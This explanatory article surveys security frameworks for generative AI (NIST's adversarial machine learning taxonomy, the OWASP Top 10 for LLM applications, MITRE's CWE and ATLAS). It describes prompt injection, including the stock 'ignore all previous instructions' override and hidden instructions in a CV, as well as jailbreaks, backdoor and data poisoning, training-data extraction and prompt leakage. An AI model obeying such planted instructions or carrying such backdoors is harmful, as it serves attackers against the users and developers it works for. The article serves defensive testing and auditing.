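# Frameworks for finding vulnerabilities and attack techniques in generative AI systems

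## What these frameworks are and the terms they use

Security frameworks for generative AI are published lists, taxonomies and databases of the ways people can attack systems such as chatbots and coding assistants, and the ways those systems can fail without an attacker. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy, which sorts attacks on machine learning into classes by stated criteria such as the attacker's goal. OWASP, a volunteer-run software security non-profit, publishes two Top 10 lists, one for applications built on language models and one for AI agents. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a growing knowledge base of linked records, each backed by evidence such as a documented attack.

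The most basic use of these frameworks is to provide a shared vocabulary. A tester who finds a problem can cite an entry that the developer and the auditor can both look up. The frameworks took many of their conventions from older catalogues of ordinary software flaws, and these conventions only partly suit language models because of how applications built on the models work.

### The parts of an LLM application

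A large language model (LLM) is a model trained to predict text that can follow instructions in ordinary language. By itself, it only takes in text and produces more text. Suppose an online shop wants an LLM assistant for its customers. The developer writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the software puts before every conversation, such as to be polite, discuss only orders, and never reveal another customer's details. The customer's message is the user input. To supply facts the model did not learn in training, such as this month's returns policy, the software searches a collection of documents and copies the best-matching passages into the model's input before it answers. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

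The developer may also add tools, which are functions such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. The model outputs a request for a tool in a set format, and the surrounding software carries it out. Memory consists of notes from earlier sessions that the software adds to the model's input in later ones. The model's output goes to the customer's screen or into another program. An agent is an LLM connected to tools, and often to memory, so that it can act in several steps.

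An attacker can reach nearly all of this. Anyone can type into the chat box, and anyone who can edit a web page, send an email or upload a file can put text where the retrieval step may find it. Tools that fetch outside content also add it to the model's input. If planted text gets into memory, it can return in a later session. Attackers can also exploit the model's output when another program runs or displays it unchecked. They can seldom edit the system prompt, but they can sometimes read it. An example in MITRE's *CWE-1427* describes a joke-telling agent whose system prompt contains a secret token. When a user asks what the agent knows about its secret, it replies with a joke followed by the token. MITRE advises keeping secrets out of the system prompt altogether.

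*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, also covers the period before anyone uses the system. It divides an AI system into a training environment and an operation environment, and assumes that data from daily use flows back into later rounds of training. Under that assumption, a customer's message today can shape the model next month.

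### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow instructions its developer did not intend. It is direct if the user types it and indirect if someone has hidden it in content the model reads.

MITRE illustrates the direct form of prompt injection with a small program that explains the difference between two entries in a catalogue. The program inserts two entry numbers from the user into a prewritten question. In the example, the user supplies a number followed by a request to ignore all previous instructions and write a pirate-style poem about a parrot. The program inserts all of this text into the question, and the output contains both a short explanation and some pirate verse.

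*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example of indirect prompt injection. A recruiter asks an LLM to score CVs, and one candidate has added hidden text to a CV with an instruction to approve it for interview. The recruiter's own software delivers the instruction to the model, without the candidate ever touching the recruiter's system.

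Both tricks work because the model receives instructions and data in the same stream. Software first splits the system prompt, the retrieved passages and the user's message into tokens (short pieces of text, each represented by a number) and joins them into one sequence. The model then predicts what should come next. Willison, who coined the term in 2022, writes in *Prompt injection* (2025) that any difference between instructions and user input is "flattened down to that sequence of integers". A model can therefore follow instructions in retrieved text even when nobody is attacking it. Willison's software documentation once contained a sample command asking a model to pretend to be a witty gerbil. Somebody else built a RAG chatbot on that documentation and asked it about the meaning of life. The search always returns its closest match, however poor, so it retrieved the gerbil passage, and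 the chatbot answered as a gerbil.

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack on databases. In SQL injection, a website builds a database command by pasting in a visitor's text, so a visitor can type fragments of a command and have the database run them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep command and data separate so that the database never interprets the data as a command. An LLM has no equivalent separation, so David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. The blog post proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program with privileges that someone with fewer privileges can cause it to misuse. On this view, the damage depends on what the developer has connected to the model. An attack on a translation app might only make it write like a pirate, while an attack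 on an agent could, at worst, do whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

Developers try to mark which text is untrusted, and this helps somewhat. In 2023 Willison tested advice from an OpenAI training course to enclose untrusted text in special punctuation. He got the model to write a poem about a panda by entering what looked like a finished summary, followed by a request for the poem, and he did not have to tamper with the punctuation. Research that Willison has since discussed found that models infer the source of text partly from its style, not only from its label. The broadest test he reports is *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tuned attacks to each of 12 published defences against injection and jailbreaking. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve a stated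 result, exceeded 90% against most of the defences, although the rates originally reported for the majority were near zero. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, a 2026 survey of the field by Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, still lists hostile instructions in ordinary language as an unresolved challenge.

A jailbreak is input that makes a model drop its safety rules. Willison counts an attack as prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from somebody else, so a person who coaxes a bare model past its built-in refusals is jailbreaking it. The user normally carries out a jailbreak but is often the target of an indirect injection. The distinction matters to anyone buying protection, because a detector trained on known jailbreaks may stop a user from getting a forbidden recipe but miss an email with instructions for an assistant to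 forward the latest sales figures.

In practice, prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap. Many chat products keep some of their safety rules in the system prompt, so an injection that overrides the prompt is also a jailbreak. Kiribuchi and colleagues observe that the two terms frequently refer to the same attack, and they prefer "prompt injection" because it describes the mechanism, while "jailbreak" describes the result. Some frameworks count jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection and others list it separately, so different teams may categorize the same attack differently in their test results.

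### The older records of software flaws

Security people had been cataloguing flaws for decades before chatbots, and four of their catalogues matter here.

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a list of individual vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a flaw in a particular system that an attacker can use, and each CVE record describes one, typically in one product. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the list is meant to let different parties exchange information and be confident that they mean the same flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) gives a total of 327,000 records, and Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that more than 530 organisations are authorised to issue CVE identifiers. CVE-2024-3303, which appears in GCVE's *CWE 1427*, is a typical record with an AI component.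 It concerns GitLab, a platform where software teams store code and discuss problems in numbered "issues". An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. The record gives the affected versions, from 16.0 up to the releases that fixed the problem (17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2), so an administrator knows what to install.

MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of weaknesses, which are general types of flaw. A vulnerability is an instance of a weakness in a particular system. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* gives CWE's main goal as prevention, since programmers and designers who know the weaknesses can avoid them before release, when flaws are inexpensive to fix. One weakness can be the root cause of the vulnerabilities in many CVE records. GitLab's record lists CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection, as the cause of its vulnerability.

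MITRE ATT&CK records how intruders behave, whereas CVE and CWE describe flaws in software. ATT&CK sorts this behavior into tactics and techniques. A tactic is what an attacker is trying to achieve at one stage of an attack, such as getting a first foothold in a network. A technique is a way of achieving it, such as sending a deceptive email, and a sub-technique is a more specific form, such as sending one with an infected attachment. Defenders use ATT&CK to work out which techniques they could detect or block. ATLAS applies the same scheme to attacks on AI systems.

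The original OWASP Top 10 is the simplest of the four. It is a ranked list of the most critical security risks in web applications, written for developers, and OWASP updates it roughly every three years. MITRE notes that the list's categories are more general than CWE entries and that OWASP maps them to specific CWE numbers, so developers can look up the details.

The GitLab case shows how the terms differ. The vulnerability is the flaw in those versions of GitLab. The weakness is building prompts in a way that the model fails to distinguish a user's text from the developer's instructions. The technique is prompt injection. The risk is the potential harm, in this case outsiders reading a company's private issues, weighed by its likelihood and severity. People use these terms loosely, and apply "prompt injection" in particular to all four.

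### Why the older records fit generative AI poorly

Singh and colleagues observe that surveys of traditional web security generally assume deterministic processing and clear trust boundaries. In deterministic processing, the same input always produces the same result, so one successful test shows whether a flaw exists. LLM applications usually choose each token partly at random, so MITRE advises running the same test case several times, and testing again whenever the developer changes the model or its weights (the numbers set during training). If an attack works on one try in twenty, a single test misses it 95% of the time, and twenty independent tests still miss it about 36% of the time.

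It is also harder to identify the affected product when a flaw depends on the model. A November 2026 record in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* concerns Kiro Web, a hosted programming environment from Amazon's cloud division, and ties the flaw to agents running certain models. The product's version number alone therefore doesn't fully describe what is affected.

GitLab could fix its flaw with a new release, but nobody can do the same for a model's tendency to follow planted instructions, because that tendency is spread across billions of weights and there is no faulty line to correct. Further training can make the behaviour rarer but can't guarantee that it is gone. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues on related grounds that hostile prompts and poisoned training data look like vulnerabilities but do not meet the CVE definition, and that CVE records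 should describe the surrounding software. NVIDIA has a stake in the answer because it releases its own models, but a working group that reports to the CVE Board, which oversees the programme, has also stressed that most issues arise in applications, not models.

The new entries still reflect the old way of thinking. MITRE files CWE-1427 under command injection, the family that includes SQL injection, and rates cleaning user input as a highly effective remedy. That works in the parrot example, because the program needs only two entry numbers and can reject anything else. But an assistant that summarises email has to accept whatever a stranger writes, and David C warns that an attacker can rephrase a blocked instruction in endless ways. MITRE also says that adding refusal instructions to the system prompt significantly reduces the risk, while Willison calls this "prompt begging" and considers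 it a waste of time. MITRE's ratings look too generous for applications that take in free text.

Some harm involves no software bug. Singh and colleagues matched OWASP's ten risks for LLM applications to entries in CWE, a catalogue of coding errors, and found counterparts for all but misinformation. An assistant that invents a returns policy may be running exactly as its programmers wrote it, so the failure doesn't fit any CWE entry.

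The older records are still useful. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, published in April 2026, contains 17 of the 944 weaknesses in the CWE catalogue. Four are specific to AI, and the other thirteen are familiar faults such as missing permission checks. MITRE notes that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities describe problems caused by ordinary faults like these. It also acknowledges that attacks on AI are still difficult to distinguish from the weaknesses they exploit.

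### What a framework can answer

A reader may want to know what can go wrong, how an attacker would cause it, or what to do about it. Few frameworks cover all three equally well, so a team that picks one suited to a different question can miss what it needs to know. OWASP's list for LLM applications is strongest on what can go wrong and offers practical advice on prevention, but Kiribuchi and colleagues find that it gives limited insight into what an attacker must be able to do. ATLAS is built around attackers' methods. Frameworks that advise on what to do recommend safeguards, which are measures that prevent, limit or detect an attack. Auditors call these controls.

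One of the main uses of these frameworks is red-teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it with its owner's permission. Red-teaming produces a record of which attacks worked, how often, and against which version of the system.

An audit checks a system and its paperwork against stated requirements, using evidence that another person can inspect. Instead of attempting attacks, an auditor may ask for the red team's report, the list of safeguards and proof that somebody fixed the problems the testers found.

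## The NIST taxonomy of attacks on machine learning

A red team can check its plan against a taxonomy, which may include attacks its members don't know. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) sort attacks by when they happen, what the attacker wants, which parts of the system the attacker can access and how much the attacker knows. They do not sort attacks by how common or damaging they are. They cover adversarial machine learning, meaning attacks that exploit the way models learn from data. They leave break-ins on the underlying servers to ordinary security taxonomies and exclude failures that no attacker provoked, such as inaccuracy.

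### Authors, readers and editions

NIST published the report in March 2025 as NIST AI 100-2e2025. Its six authors came from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco, and the US and UK governments' AI safety and security institutes. They wrote it for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems. The guidance is voluntary. The authors relied on published research, conversations with experts and their own work, and they don't claim the report is complete. They counted more than 11,354 papers on the subject since 2021 and chose the "most widely studied and currently effective attacks".

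The 2025 edition is still the latest final version, but NIST released a draft of its successor, SP 2400-102 E2026, on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) keeps the same criteria but replaces "AI" with "SI", which NIST (2026) spells out as "Super Intelligence". The draft concentrates on agents and adds a separate index of attacks on them. NIST said in March 2025 that it planned to update the taxonomy every year, but the draft took twenty months. The 2025 edition is the better one to cite as a stable reference until NIST finishes the new one.

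### The criteria

Vassilev and colleagues first classify attacks by the type of system. Predictive AI assigns a label or a number to its input, as a spam filter does, while generative AI produces text, images or other content. Some attacks, including poisoning, work on both types, but others apply mainly to one. The typical attack on a deployed predictive model is evasion, in which someone slightly alters an input to get a wrong answer, such as changing a stop sign so that a car's vision system reads it as a speed limit sign. Vassilev and colleagues give generative systems a separate taxonomy because these systems have instructions that attackers can try to override and refusals they can try to get around.

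The next criterion is the stage of the life cycle at which the attacker acts, either training or deployment. The damage may come much later. For a generative model, training usually means pre-training on a huge general dataset followed by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. Separate organisations often carry out these steps, so the online shop from the previous section could inherit a problem that an attacker planted at another company long before the shop chose its model.

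NIST defines an attacker's goal as the property of the system that the attacker wants to violate. Availability means that other people can use the system when they need it. Integrity means that the system does its intended job rather than the attacker's. NIST uses "privacy" more broadly than most people would, to cover restricted information that includes the model's own weights and design. Security specialists would normally call this confidentiality. For generative AI, NIST adds a fourth goal, misuse enablement, which means getting around restrictions that the owner has placed on the system. The taxonomy does not distinguish between kinds of forbidden content, since the same tricks tend to work for all of them.

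Capability describes what the attacker can touch. There are four capabilities for generative AI:

- Training data control is the ability to add or change some of the training examples.
- Model control is the ability to change the weights, either because they are public or because the provider lets customers fine-tune the model.
- Query access is the ability to send the model input and read its output, as any customer of the shop can.
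- Resource control is the ability to change documents or web pages that the model will read while it is running.

NIST lists six attacker capabilities for predictive AI. They include control of the source code and, confusingly, "label limit", which is a restriction on the attacker. Under a label limit, an attacker can, for example, add images to a training set but cannot choose their labels.

The taxonomy describes three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its defences. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what an ordinary user sees, and gray-box covers the range in between. White-box attackers are rare in practice, but testers assume them to find out how bad an attack could be. An attacker with limited capabilities can still know a lot about the system. For example, a customer who can only type into the shop's chat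 box may know every weight of the model behind it if the shop uses an openly released one. Attackers can also develop a prompt on an open model and then try it on a closed one, where it sometimes works too.

### Goals and attack classes for generative AI

The index in the 2025 edition gives each class of attack an identifier, such as NISTAML.023 for backdoor poisoning. Many classes appear under more than one goal because an attacker can use the same method for different purposes.

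| Goal | What the attacker is after | Classes in the index |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Stopping others from using the system reliably | Data poisoning, prompt injection, indirect prompt injection |
| Integrity | Output that serves the attacker | Data poisoning, targeted poisoning, backdoor poisoning, prompt injection, indirect prompt injection, misaligned outputs |
| Privacy | Restricted information about the model, its training data or the data it can reach | Data extraction, training data attacks, membership inference, prompt extraction, backdoor poisoning, prompt injection, indirect prompt injection, leaking information from user interactions, compromising connected resources |
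| Misuse enablement | Output or actions that the owner has tried to block | Prompt injection |

Data poisoning is any tampering with training data. Targeted poisoning changes the model's response to particular queries. Backdoor poisoning makes the model behave as the attacker chose whenever the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. Membership inference tests whether a given record was in the training data. Prompt extraction gets the model to reveal its system prompt.

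The index is less consistent than the criteria. Its fifth heading, supply chain attacks, covers model poisoning, in which an attacker offers people a model that the attacker has already tampered with. This heading does not belong in a list of goals because a supply chain is a means of attack. Fine-tuning circumvention, in which someone retrains a model to remove its refusals, is a clear case of misuse enablement but has no identifier. The index uses NISTAML.037 for "training data attacks" under privacy, but the body of the report uses it for a passage about poisoning. In a June 2025 notice on its web page for Vassilev and colleagues' report, NIST also acknowledges an error on the page where the index begins. Testers who cite an entry would do well to give both its name and its number.

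### A poisoned fine-tuning dataset

Suppose the shop fine-tunes its assistant on a public collection of customer service conversations that anyone can contribute to. An attacker adds conversations about one brand of headphones in which the support worker recommends a fraudulent repair site. After training, the assistant behaves normally until a customer asks about those headphones, and then it recommends the site.

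The attack takes place in the training stage, specifically during fine-tuning. Its goal is an integrity violation, because the assistant now serves the attacker's purpose. The attacker's capability is training data control over part of the dataset, with no access to the model. The attack is black-box because it can succeed without any knowledge of the model. A strict classifier might call it gray-box if the attacker knows that the shop uses this collection, since that is partial knowledge of the training data. The attack class is targeted poisoning.

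Small changes to the scenario change its classification. If the bad behaviour depends on a secret phrase that only the attacker would type, the attack is classed as backdoor poisoning, and the attacker also needs query access to enter the phrase. If the phrase switches off the assistant's refusals, the attacker's goal becomes misuse enablement. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which poisoned human feedback, the ratings developers use to train a model's behaviour, produced such a trigger, which worked as a universal jailbreak.

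An attacker may need to poison very little data. In the slides *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, Vassilev (2025) puts the share of poisoned data that can cause failures at about 0.001%, or a thousand documents in a pre-training set of 100 million. The figure can't apply directly to a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples, where it would come to a tenth of one example. Vassilev says only that fine-tuning may also be vulnerable.

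If the attacker had instead published a ready-made model with the same habit trained in, the capability would be model control and the class would be model poisoning. The difference affects how the problem can be found. Searching the shop's dataset might turn up the headphone conversations, but it would not expose a backdoor in a model that arrived already poisoned. Researchers have found that such backdoors can survive both fine-tuning and further safety training. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that dataset publishers release cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data. These protect against an attacker who, for example, buys a lapsed web address on a dataset's list and replaces the page. They do not help if the data was already poisoned when the publisher computed the hash, as it would be in the shop's case.

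### Extracting memorised training data

Language models can memorise passages from their training data word for word, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. To extract these passages, an attacker can give the model the beginnings of many texts and let it continue. Most of the output is invented, so the attacker needs a way to pick out the memorised parts. Researchers who extracted training data from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, used membership inference for this.

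A simple form of membership inference uses the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a piece of text. Training reduces the loss on the training examples, so an unusually low loss suggests that the text was in the training data. The attacker picks a threshold, such as the average loss on training examples, and classifies any text with a lower loss as training data. The test produces both false positives and false negatives. For instance, a common phrase can be easy to predict whether or not the model has memorised it.

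The model memorises the text during training, but the attack takes place at the deployment stage, once the model is in use. The attacker's goal is a privacy compromise, and the capability is query access. It helps if the service also returns token probabilities, because the attacker can calculate the loss from them. The attack can be black-box, though it works better if the attacker already knows part of the text. Researchers recovered fragments of *New York Times* articles by supplying a single sentence and repeatedly letting the model continue. Knowing that sentence makes the attack gray-box, because the attacker has a little of the training data. Vassilev and colleagues also note that larger models are more prone to reproducing training text exactly.

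The class is data extraction, NISTAML.038, but that entry also covers the extraction of private documents that a RAG system has placed in the model's input. The two cases have the same stage, goal and capability but need different remedies. If the shop's assistant reveals a customer's address because the search step fetched it, a programmer can restrict the search. The shop may have to retrain the model or filter its output if the address is in the weights. If a tester reports only "NISTAML.038", the developer can't tell which remedy is needed.

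### Changes since the 2023 edition

The previous edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), which NIST dates to 2023 but published in January 2024, used the same five criteria. Most of the changes are in the half on generative AI. The 2025 edition adds sections on agents and on benchmarks for measuring vulnerability. It drops the heading "abuse violations", which the earlier edition treated as one result of indirect prompt injection. The section on direct prompt injection now covers "direct prompting attacks", a wider term for anything the system's main user does to attack it.

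The index is also new. Vassilev hopes that precise references will help companies build products that check compliance, and help universities plan courses.

The 2025 taxonomy drops the earlier edition's section on deserialization, the step in which software loads a saved model from a file, and has no class for attacks that exploit it. Some file formats let an attacker hide code that runs during loading. Vassilev's slides still warn about this, citing CVE-2019-6446 for pickle, a common Python format. A team that worked from the taxonomy alone could be compromised by opening a downloaded model to check it for backdoors.

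### The limits of safeguards and their cost

Nobody has proved that the machine learning algorithms in wide use are secure, as cryptographers can often do for their methods under stated conditions. Developers therefore adopt safeguards because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a mathematical limit, the finding that if a model has any probability of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it.

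An attacker still has to find the prompt. The NIST taxonomy considers testing before release worthwhile because closing off the easier routes can make an attack take more effort than many attackers will spend. But it advises developers to assume, when designing applications, that the model will produce malicious output if an attacker can reach it. This is close to David C's advice to treat the model as a confusable deputy.

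Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, has since proved further limits on how robust AI security can be. The proof extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which in one form states that for any checking procedure there are truths it cannot establish. NIST (2026) presents the result as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems rather than securing them only once.

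Published evidence for particular safeguards is weak too. Researchers test their defences under different assumptions, so the results often cannot be compared, and defences that look strong at first tend to fail against attacks their designers did not foresee. Vassilev and colleagues want anyone who proposes a defence to try hard to break it themselves. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports overcoming 12 published defences, which suggests that this does not happen enough.

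Hardening a model against attack can also make it less accurate and less fair, while models optimised only for accuracy tend to be easier to attack. The NIST report recommends comparing options by Pareto optimality. A system is Pareto optimal if no available alternative improves one quality without making another worse. This rules out any option that is worse than an alternative in some way and better in none, but the organisation must still decide for itself between an accurate system and a robust one.

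Differential privacy defends against membership inference by adding random noise during training, so that no single record has much influence on the result. In its basic form, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a number the developer chooses. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7. Smaller values protect people better but make the model less accurate, so developers often choose large ones. The 2020 US Census release, which consisted of statistics rather than a model, used ε = 19.61, for which the factor is roughly 330 million. This guarantees very little, but the actual protection may be much better because the guarantee is calculated for the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring the actual protection by experiment. A developer can plant distinctive made-up records, known as canaries, in the training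 data and test whether an attacker can extract them.

### Using the taxonomy to look for vulnerabilities

The taxonomy is most practical as a grid, with the four generative goals down the side and the four capabilities across the top. A team can write its planned tests in the sixteen boxes. Suppose the shop's testers have spent all their time on jailbreaks, which go under misuse enablement and query access. They will see that they have no tests under availability and resource control, where one possible attack is a planted product page with text forbidding the assistant to use its search tool. The team may have good reason to leave some boxes empty, but it has to state that reason.

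A filled box shows that the team remembered a class of attack, but not how well they tested it, since a single role-play prompt and ten thousand automatically generated prompts go in the same box. The shop also cannot use the taxonomy to decide which box to start with if it has only a week. Vassilev and colleagues name some benchmarks and testing tools, including AgentDojo for prompt injection against agents, but they set out no procedure, number of attempts or pass mark. They cite attacks from research and describe some real-world ones, but do not keep a record of incidents for each class. They also say that the taxonomy "deliberately leaves aside" how an organisation should decide whether to use a system given these risks.

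NIST has good reasons to classify attacks without ranking them or prescribing tests. Any ranking depends on the system: leaked training data could be a disaster for a hospital but a minor matter for a company that trained its model on its own published manuals. The authors decline to recommend an acceptable level of risk for similar reasons. Test procedures go out of date quickly, whereas the taxonomy's criteria have lasted from the 2023 edition into the 2026 draft, even as NIST's attention moved from chatbots to agents. A taxonomy can also include attacks that nobody has yet carried out in earnest, such as the theoretically undetectable backdoors that Vassilev and colleagues discuss, which a record of incidents would omit until they caused harm.

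The taxonomy is built from research papers, so it reflects what researchers study, which may differ from what attackers do. A team can correct for this by also using a ranked list or a collection of real cases. The faults in the index are harder to work around. NIST wants other standards to build on its terms, and they can do so safely only if each identifier has a single meaning.

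## The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks the ten risks its contributors consider most serious in software built on language models. A team with only a week for testing can use the ranking to decide where to start, which the NIST taxonomy doesn't help with. OWASP's GenAI Security Project released the current edition on 3 August 2026, and OWASP (2026) credits it to hundreds of AI security experts. In a press release, OWASP (2026) reported more than 10,000 downloads in the first 48 hours.

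The document is free and is not legally binding. Auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's material as a baseline anyway, according to Respan (2026), a company that sells tools for testing AI agents.

### What an entry contains

Each entry has an identifier, such as LLM03:2026 for Excessive Agency. The year matters because OWASP reuses the numbers. LLM06 was Excessive Agency in 2025 and is now Unbounded Consumption. Each entry explains the risk and its causes, describes possible attacks, and recommends safeguards. Some entries include more, such as the tiered safeguards in Sensitive Information Disclosure, which a team can introduce gradually, and the severity scale in Hidden Context Exposure, which grades leaks from informational to critical. An appendix maps the ten risks to nine other frameworks.

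### The ten risks

The examples below use the online shop from earlier.

| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt Injection | Text planted in a product review makes the assistant recommend a fake shop |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | The assistant gives one customer another customer's address |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive Agency | The assistant only needs to look up orders, but its database account can also delete them |
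| 4 | 3 | Supply Chain | The shop downloads a model that is not what its web page describes |
| 5 | 4 | Data and Model Poisoning | Planted training conversations teach the assistant to recommend a fraudulent repair site |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded Consumption | Somebody sends cheap requests that are very expensive for the shop to answer |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | The assistant invents a returns policy |
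| 8 | 7 | Hidden Context Exposure (formerly System Prompt Leakage) | A customer gets the assistant to list its tools and its rules for approving refunds |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | The search step fetches documents belonging to another company that shares the database |
| 10 | 5 | Improper Output Handling | The shop's website runs code in the assistant's answer when it should display it as text |

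Sensitive Information Disclosure covers leaks through logs, requests to tools and the time a model takes to respond, as well as through the assistant's final answer. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a security training site, says OWASP cites a 2023 attack that extracted more than 10,000 memorised training examples from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for about $200. According to the guide, most real leaks are more ordinary, and typically happen when a company connects the search step to a shared drive containing files that should never have been searchable.

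Two entries cover attacks missing from NIST's index. Supply Chain covers code hidden in a saved model file, and Data and Model Poisoning now covers retraining a model to remove its refusals. Supply Chain also includes "slopsquatting", in which attackers register software package names that coding assistants tend to invent, so that a developer who accepts the assistant's suggestion installs the attacker's code.

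Unbounded Consumption rose four places, the largest climb on the list. OWASP has rewritten the entry around cost asymmetry, where an attacker can spend almost nothing and leave the victim with a large bill. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations. Limiting requests is therefore not enough, and OWASP also recommends spending caps. The entry includes model theft, in which somebody copies a model's behaviour by querying it many times.

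Hidden Context Exposure used to cover only the system prompt. It now covers anything the software adds to the model's input that the user isn't supposed to see, including retrieved policy documents and tool descriptions. OWASP advises developers to assume users can discover all of this, and to keep passwords and other secrets out of it for that reason. A leak can also make other attacks easier, since a customer who knows the exact name and format of the refund tool can write a better injection.

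Vector and Embedding Weaknesses covers faults in how RAG systems store and search data. The search step usually converts each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding, then retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. These faults don't depend on the model obeying planted instructions. For instance, the software may search every company's documents before checking permissions, so the number of results reveals something even if the documents stay hidden. OWASP also cites ordinary access-control flaws in Milvus and RAGFlow, two products for storing and searching such data. Both flaws have a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

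Improper Output Handling fell five places to tenth, although OWASP widened its scope. The entry now includes control codes that a programmer's terminal may act on, and images that a chat window fetches automatically, whose web addresses can carry private data to an attacker's server. Advait Patel, who leads another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the risk fell because everything above it became more urgent. HackerDNA instead says it fell because web developers already know how to fix it. Both explanations may be right, but neither justifies skipping the test, particularly for a shop that displays the assistant's answers on a web page.

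OWASP resisted adding categories because it thought that many narrow ones would fragment the list. For example, it put instructions hidden in images or audio under Prompt Injection, and insecure code written by assistants under Improper Output Handling. The previous revision, the 2025 edition published in November 2024, changed more. It dropped Model Theft and Insecure Plugin Design from the 2023 list, divided their contents among other entries, and added System Prompt Leakage and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses.

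The ten entries describe different kinds of things, so they are not alternatives to one another as NIST's four attacker capabilities are. Prompt Injection is a method of attack, Excessive Agency is a design fault, and Sensitive Information Disclosure is an outcome. One attack can involve all three, which makes it difficult to count incidents by category.

### Excessive agency

An application has excessive agency if it lets the model cause damage when the model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated. This applies whether an attacker planted an instruction or the model misinterpreted a customer's message.

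OWASP identifies three causes of excessive agency. Excessive functionality means the model has tools or tool features that its job doesn't require. If a shop's AI assistant only needs to read email, for example, its mail tool should not also be able to send it. Excessive permissions means a tool the model does need has too much access to other systems, as when an order lookup tool uses a database account that can change and delete records. Excessive autonomy means the application carries out high-impact actions, such as refunding a thousand orders at once, without anyone confirming them.

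OWASP recommends giving the model fewer tools, narrowing what each tool does, and restricting the permissions of the account it uses. It also recommends enforcing these limits in ordinary code, since a model may ignore a limit written in its prompt. For example, if an assistant requests a £400 refund, a separate program can check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, that the customer paid at least £400, and that the order hasn't already been refunded. The program applies the same rules no matter how persuasive the text that led to the request was.

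Excessive Agency rose to third because many more applications now act on their output. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most LLM applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list began, but agents with memory and file access had become normal by 2026. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, says in OWASP's press release that expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk. Invicti, which sells application security testing, repeats that claim in its article *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), but also calls Sensitive Information Disclosure the one entry on which the expert vote and the incident data fully agree. The likeliest explanation is that disclosure ranked about the same in both, while both placed agency higher than its 2025 position.

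Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with the ranking. He told ReversingLabs that "the cure for excessive agency is more agency", because an AI system that can't change anything also can't find and repair its own security holes. This is a fair warning against removing permissions indiscriminately, but OWASP objects only to agency beyond what the task needs. An agent that repairs software, for example, needs permission to edit it but not to read payroll records. Deciding which permissions to grant is harder for an agent with a broad job, such as a general office assistant, because almost any permission might be useful eventually.

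### How OWASP ranked the risks

Practitioners' votes alone decided the order in earlier editions. For 2026, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It built classifiers to read each record and assign it to a category. Of these records, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to classify, and the rest did not count towards the ranking. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years there had been enough data to influence the decisions.

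The vote carries about 75% of the weight and the incidents about 25%. The project leaders gave the vote more weight because the list is meant to express a consensus, and they did not want one noisy year of data to override it. They say that a quarter is enough to move an entry by a tier when opinion and evidence are far apart. If V is a risk's score in the vote and I is its score from the incidents, both on the same scale, the combined score is:

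0.75 × V + 0.25 × I

This equals V + 0.25 × (I − V), so the incidents move each risk a quarter of the way from its vote score to its incident score. On a scale from 0 to 100, they can move it by at most 25 points.

Invicti, ReversingLabs and Respan give the weights but not the way OWASP turned votes and incidents into scores. A weighted average of each risk's places in the two rankings doesn't seem to produce the published order. Prompt injection came first in the vote and, by incidents, eleventh at best, so its average would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. If Sensitive Information Disclosure came second in both, its average would be 2, which would put it ahead of prompt injection. OWASP probably combined scores that preserve the size of each risk's lead, so that a large win in the vote counts for more than a narrow one.

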